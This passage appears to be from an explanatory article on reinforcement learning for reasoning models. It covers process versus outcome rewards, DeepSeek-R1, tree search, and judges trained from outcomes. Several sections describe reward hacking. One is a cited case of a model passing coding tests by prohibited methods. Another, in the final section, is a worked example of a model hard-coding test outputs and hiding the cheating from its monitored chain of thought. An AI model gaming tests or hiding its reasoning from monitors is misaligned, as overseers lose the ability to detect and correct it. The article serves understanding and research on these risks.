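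A model also has to solve some problems already before it can learn much from rewards for right answers. When DeepSeek tried the same training on smaller models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, the models didn't improve on AIME. They wrote longer answers but tended to repeat themselves.

*DeepSeek-R1* also gives three reasons for not using process reward models. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since labels from models may not be good enough and labels from people don't scale. Third, the researchers write that a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole system. They had the same worry about networks that judge final answers, so they used fixed rules to score reasoning tasks.

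This is consistent with Lightman and colleagues' results. DeepSeek's researchers agree that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They base this on their experience early in the project, give no figures, and say it doesn't mean the approach can't work.

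As with an expert's marks in Go, adding up step rewards can favour length over quality. Suppose a solver can write a short solution of three lines, each scored 0.9, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. It can also write a long one of six lines, each scored 0.8, which is right only 60% of the time:

| Solution | Right answers | Sum of scores | Product of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
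| Short | 90% | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Long | 60% | 4.8 | 0.26 | 0.8 |

A solver that maximises the sum will write the long solution. The short solution does better under the product, which Lightman and colleagues use, and under the lowest score, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues use to rank solutions. More generally, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that training on step rewards is sure to give the best final results only if every action that maximises the expected total of step rewards is also best for the outcome. Judging each score on its own is not enough to establish this. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small language models, also warns that process feedback can produce overly long reasoning if nothing constrains the solution as a whole.

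Fixed rules work only where somebody can write them, so DeepSeek still used reward models to train the final DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, such as writing tasks. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on their scores risked reward hacking. Rules can also be incomplete. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can sometimes pass a coding task's automatic tests by methods the task prohibits.

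### Why Go's search does not carry over easily

AlphaGo Zero didn't need anyone to judge its moves because it used a search to improve on its policy's choices. DeepSeek tried the same approach with text. Its model marked the steps in its reasoning, and a tree search guided by a value model looked for answers. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the search could improve answers when it used a value model trained beforehand, but repeating the cycle didn't keep improving the models.

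Part of the problem is the number of possible continuations. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1280 different passages of 256 tokens. Most are gibberish, but a huge number make sense. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the model could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang explains that AlphaGo Zero's search rule is poorly suited to language models because it relies on trying the same move many times, and a language model will almost never produce the same continuation twice. If 100 search passes from the same point lead to 100 different continuations, each gets one visit and 1% of the training target, so the target doesn't distinguish good continuations from bad ones.

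Jang also points out that the value of a Go position is concrete, because finished games show who won. It is harder to train a network to estimate whether half a page of reasoning will lead to a solution. DeepSeek had this difficulty too. Its value model guided every step of the search, so its errors affected everything the model wrote. Jang adds that AlphaGo's rule for choosing moves might be too greedy for text and favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help solve the problem.

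He thinks it's still an open question whether the idea will return. Mathematics seems to him better suited to such a search than a business negotiation, because in mathematics one can back up and try another route. Language models already do something similar within a single solution when they abandon one approach and try another.

*DeepSearch* (2025) describes one attempt to use tree search in training a reasoning model. It treats every 256 tokens as a move, so a solution of up to 16,384 tokens has at most 64 moves. The researchers also tried moves of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer moves left fewer branches to explore and made the search less likely to find a correct solution. Moves of 256 tokens gave the best balance. A fixed length avoids the need to define a step by its meaning, but a move can end in the middle of an argument.

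### Learning to judge steps from outcomes, 2026

Uesato and colleagues noticed that a reward model trained on final answers learned to recognise good steps. In 2026, Fan and colleagues turned this into a training method. They give a language model a finished solution and have it reason in writing, label each step as valid or not, and judge whether the solution is correct. The reward is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but a model that finds a mistake is more likely to give the right verdict, so training can strengthen careful checking.

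The method trains a judge of solutions, not a solver. With only 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong, it greatly improved two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Judge | ProcessBench F1 before | After | First errors found in agent tasks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 | 43.7% | 49.1% |

The better of the two trained judges beat GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), neither of which had special training for the task, but it did not beat OpenAI's older o1-mini (87.9). Two earlier methods that also learned only from outcomes reached at most 45.3, even with 197,000 labelled solutions. Those methods score steps directly, without written thinking. When Fan and colleagues had their judge skip the written thinking, its gain on ProcessBench fell from 13.9 points to 0.7.

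The gains were much smaller in agent tasks, where a model searches for information or uses software over several turns. A third judge, Qwen3-8B-Thinking, improved by 4.5 points on average but got 3.2 points worse on one of the four sets of tasks. Fan and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality:

information about the steps ≥ H(D|R) − h(e) − H(D|Y,R)

The left side is how much the judge's written thinking reveals about which steps are valid. On the right, H(D|R) is the uncertainty about the correct verdict D after the judge has read the solution but before it starts thinking. R is the network's internal representation of what it has read. h(e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate e, and H(D|Y,R) is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the judge also knew the true step labels Y.

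Suppose half of the solutions are correct and reading alone doesn't help, so the first term is 1 bit. If the judge's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, h(e) is 0.47 bits. In maths, valid steps nearly guarantee a right answer, so the last term is close to 0 and the thinking must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. An agent can fail without any clearly invalid step, for example by never looking up a fact it needed, so the last term can be larger. If it is 0.5 bits, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

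The inequality applies to the written thinking and doesn't guarantee that the step labels are correct. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at overall verdicts while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without locating the mistake. They recommend starting from models that already reason well step by step, and stopping training when verdicts no longer improve and the written thinking gets shorter.

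Getting better at finding errors also did little to help the judge choose answers. When choosing among eight solutions written by another model, the judge, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, picked one with the right answer 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. Majority voting reached 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. Testing whether such a judge can replace human labels in reinforcement learning would require training a solver on its step labels and checking whether the solver learns to exploit them.

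### The risk in rewarding written reasoning

The reasoning a language model writes before its answer, called its *chain of thought*, helps it solve the problem. People can also read it to find out how the model reached its answer and whether it cheated. Training that rewards the reasoning for looking good could make it less informative.

Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of its programming tasks, but can pass the automatic tests every time by storing the expected outputs in its code. A grader reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.7 from the reward if the model writes that it is going to do this. The average rewards are:

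| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it in its reasoning | 0.3 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 |

With the penalty, open cheating earns less reward than honest work, but hidden cheating still earns the most. If the model can cheat without writing about it, training reinforces hidden cheating, and people reading the model's reasoning lose their best evidence of it.

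Whether a model can do so depends on how much it needs the text. As Uesato and colleagues pointed out in 2022, written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning. The model may need the written lines to get a long calculation right, but it needs far less text to decide to cheat.

Lightman and colleagues expected the opposite effect. They argued that process supervision makes reasoning easier to interpret because it rewards models for following a process that people endorse. This is plausible when the model reaches its answer through the written reasoning, as in their maths problems. But when an undesirable action raises the final reward, process supervision may only teach the model to write acceptable reasoning, without changing how it acts.

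OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct incentive to make the reasoning look good to a grader. It also means that training can't directly correct bad reasoning that ends in a right answer, a kind of error that feedback on steps reduced in the school maths experiment.

DeepSeek trained R1 with feedback on both answers and reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the one for safety scored the reasoning as well. DeepSeek also rewarded the chain of thought for its share of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

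Hiding the reasoning from graders may not protect it completely, since the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. For example, a model that learns to leave doubts out of its answers may start leaving them out of its reasoning too.
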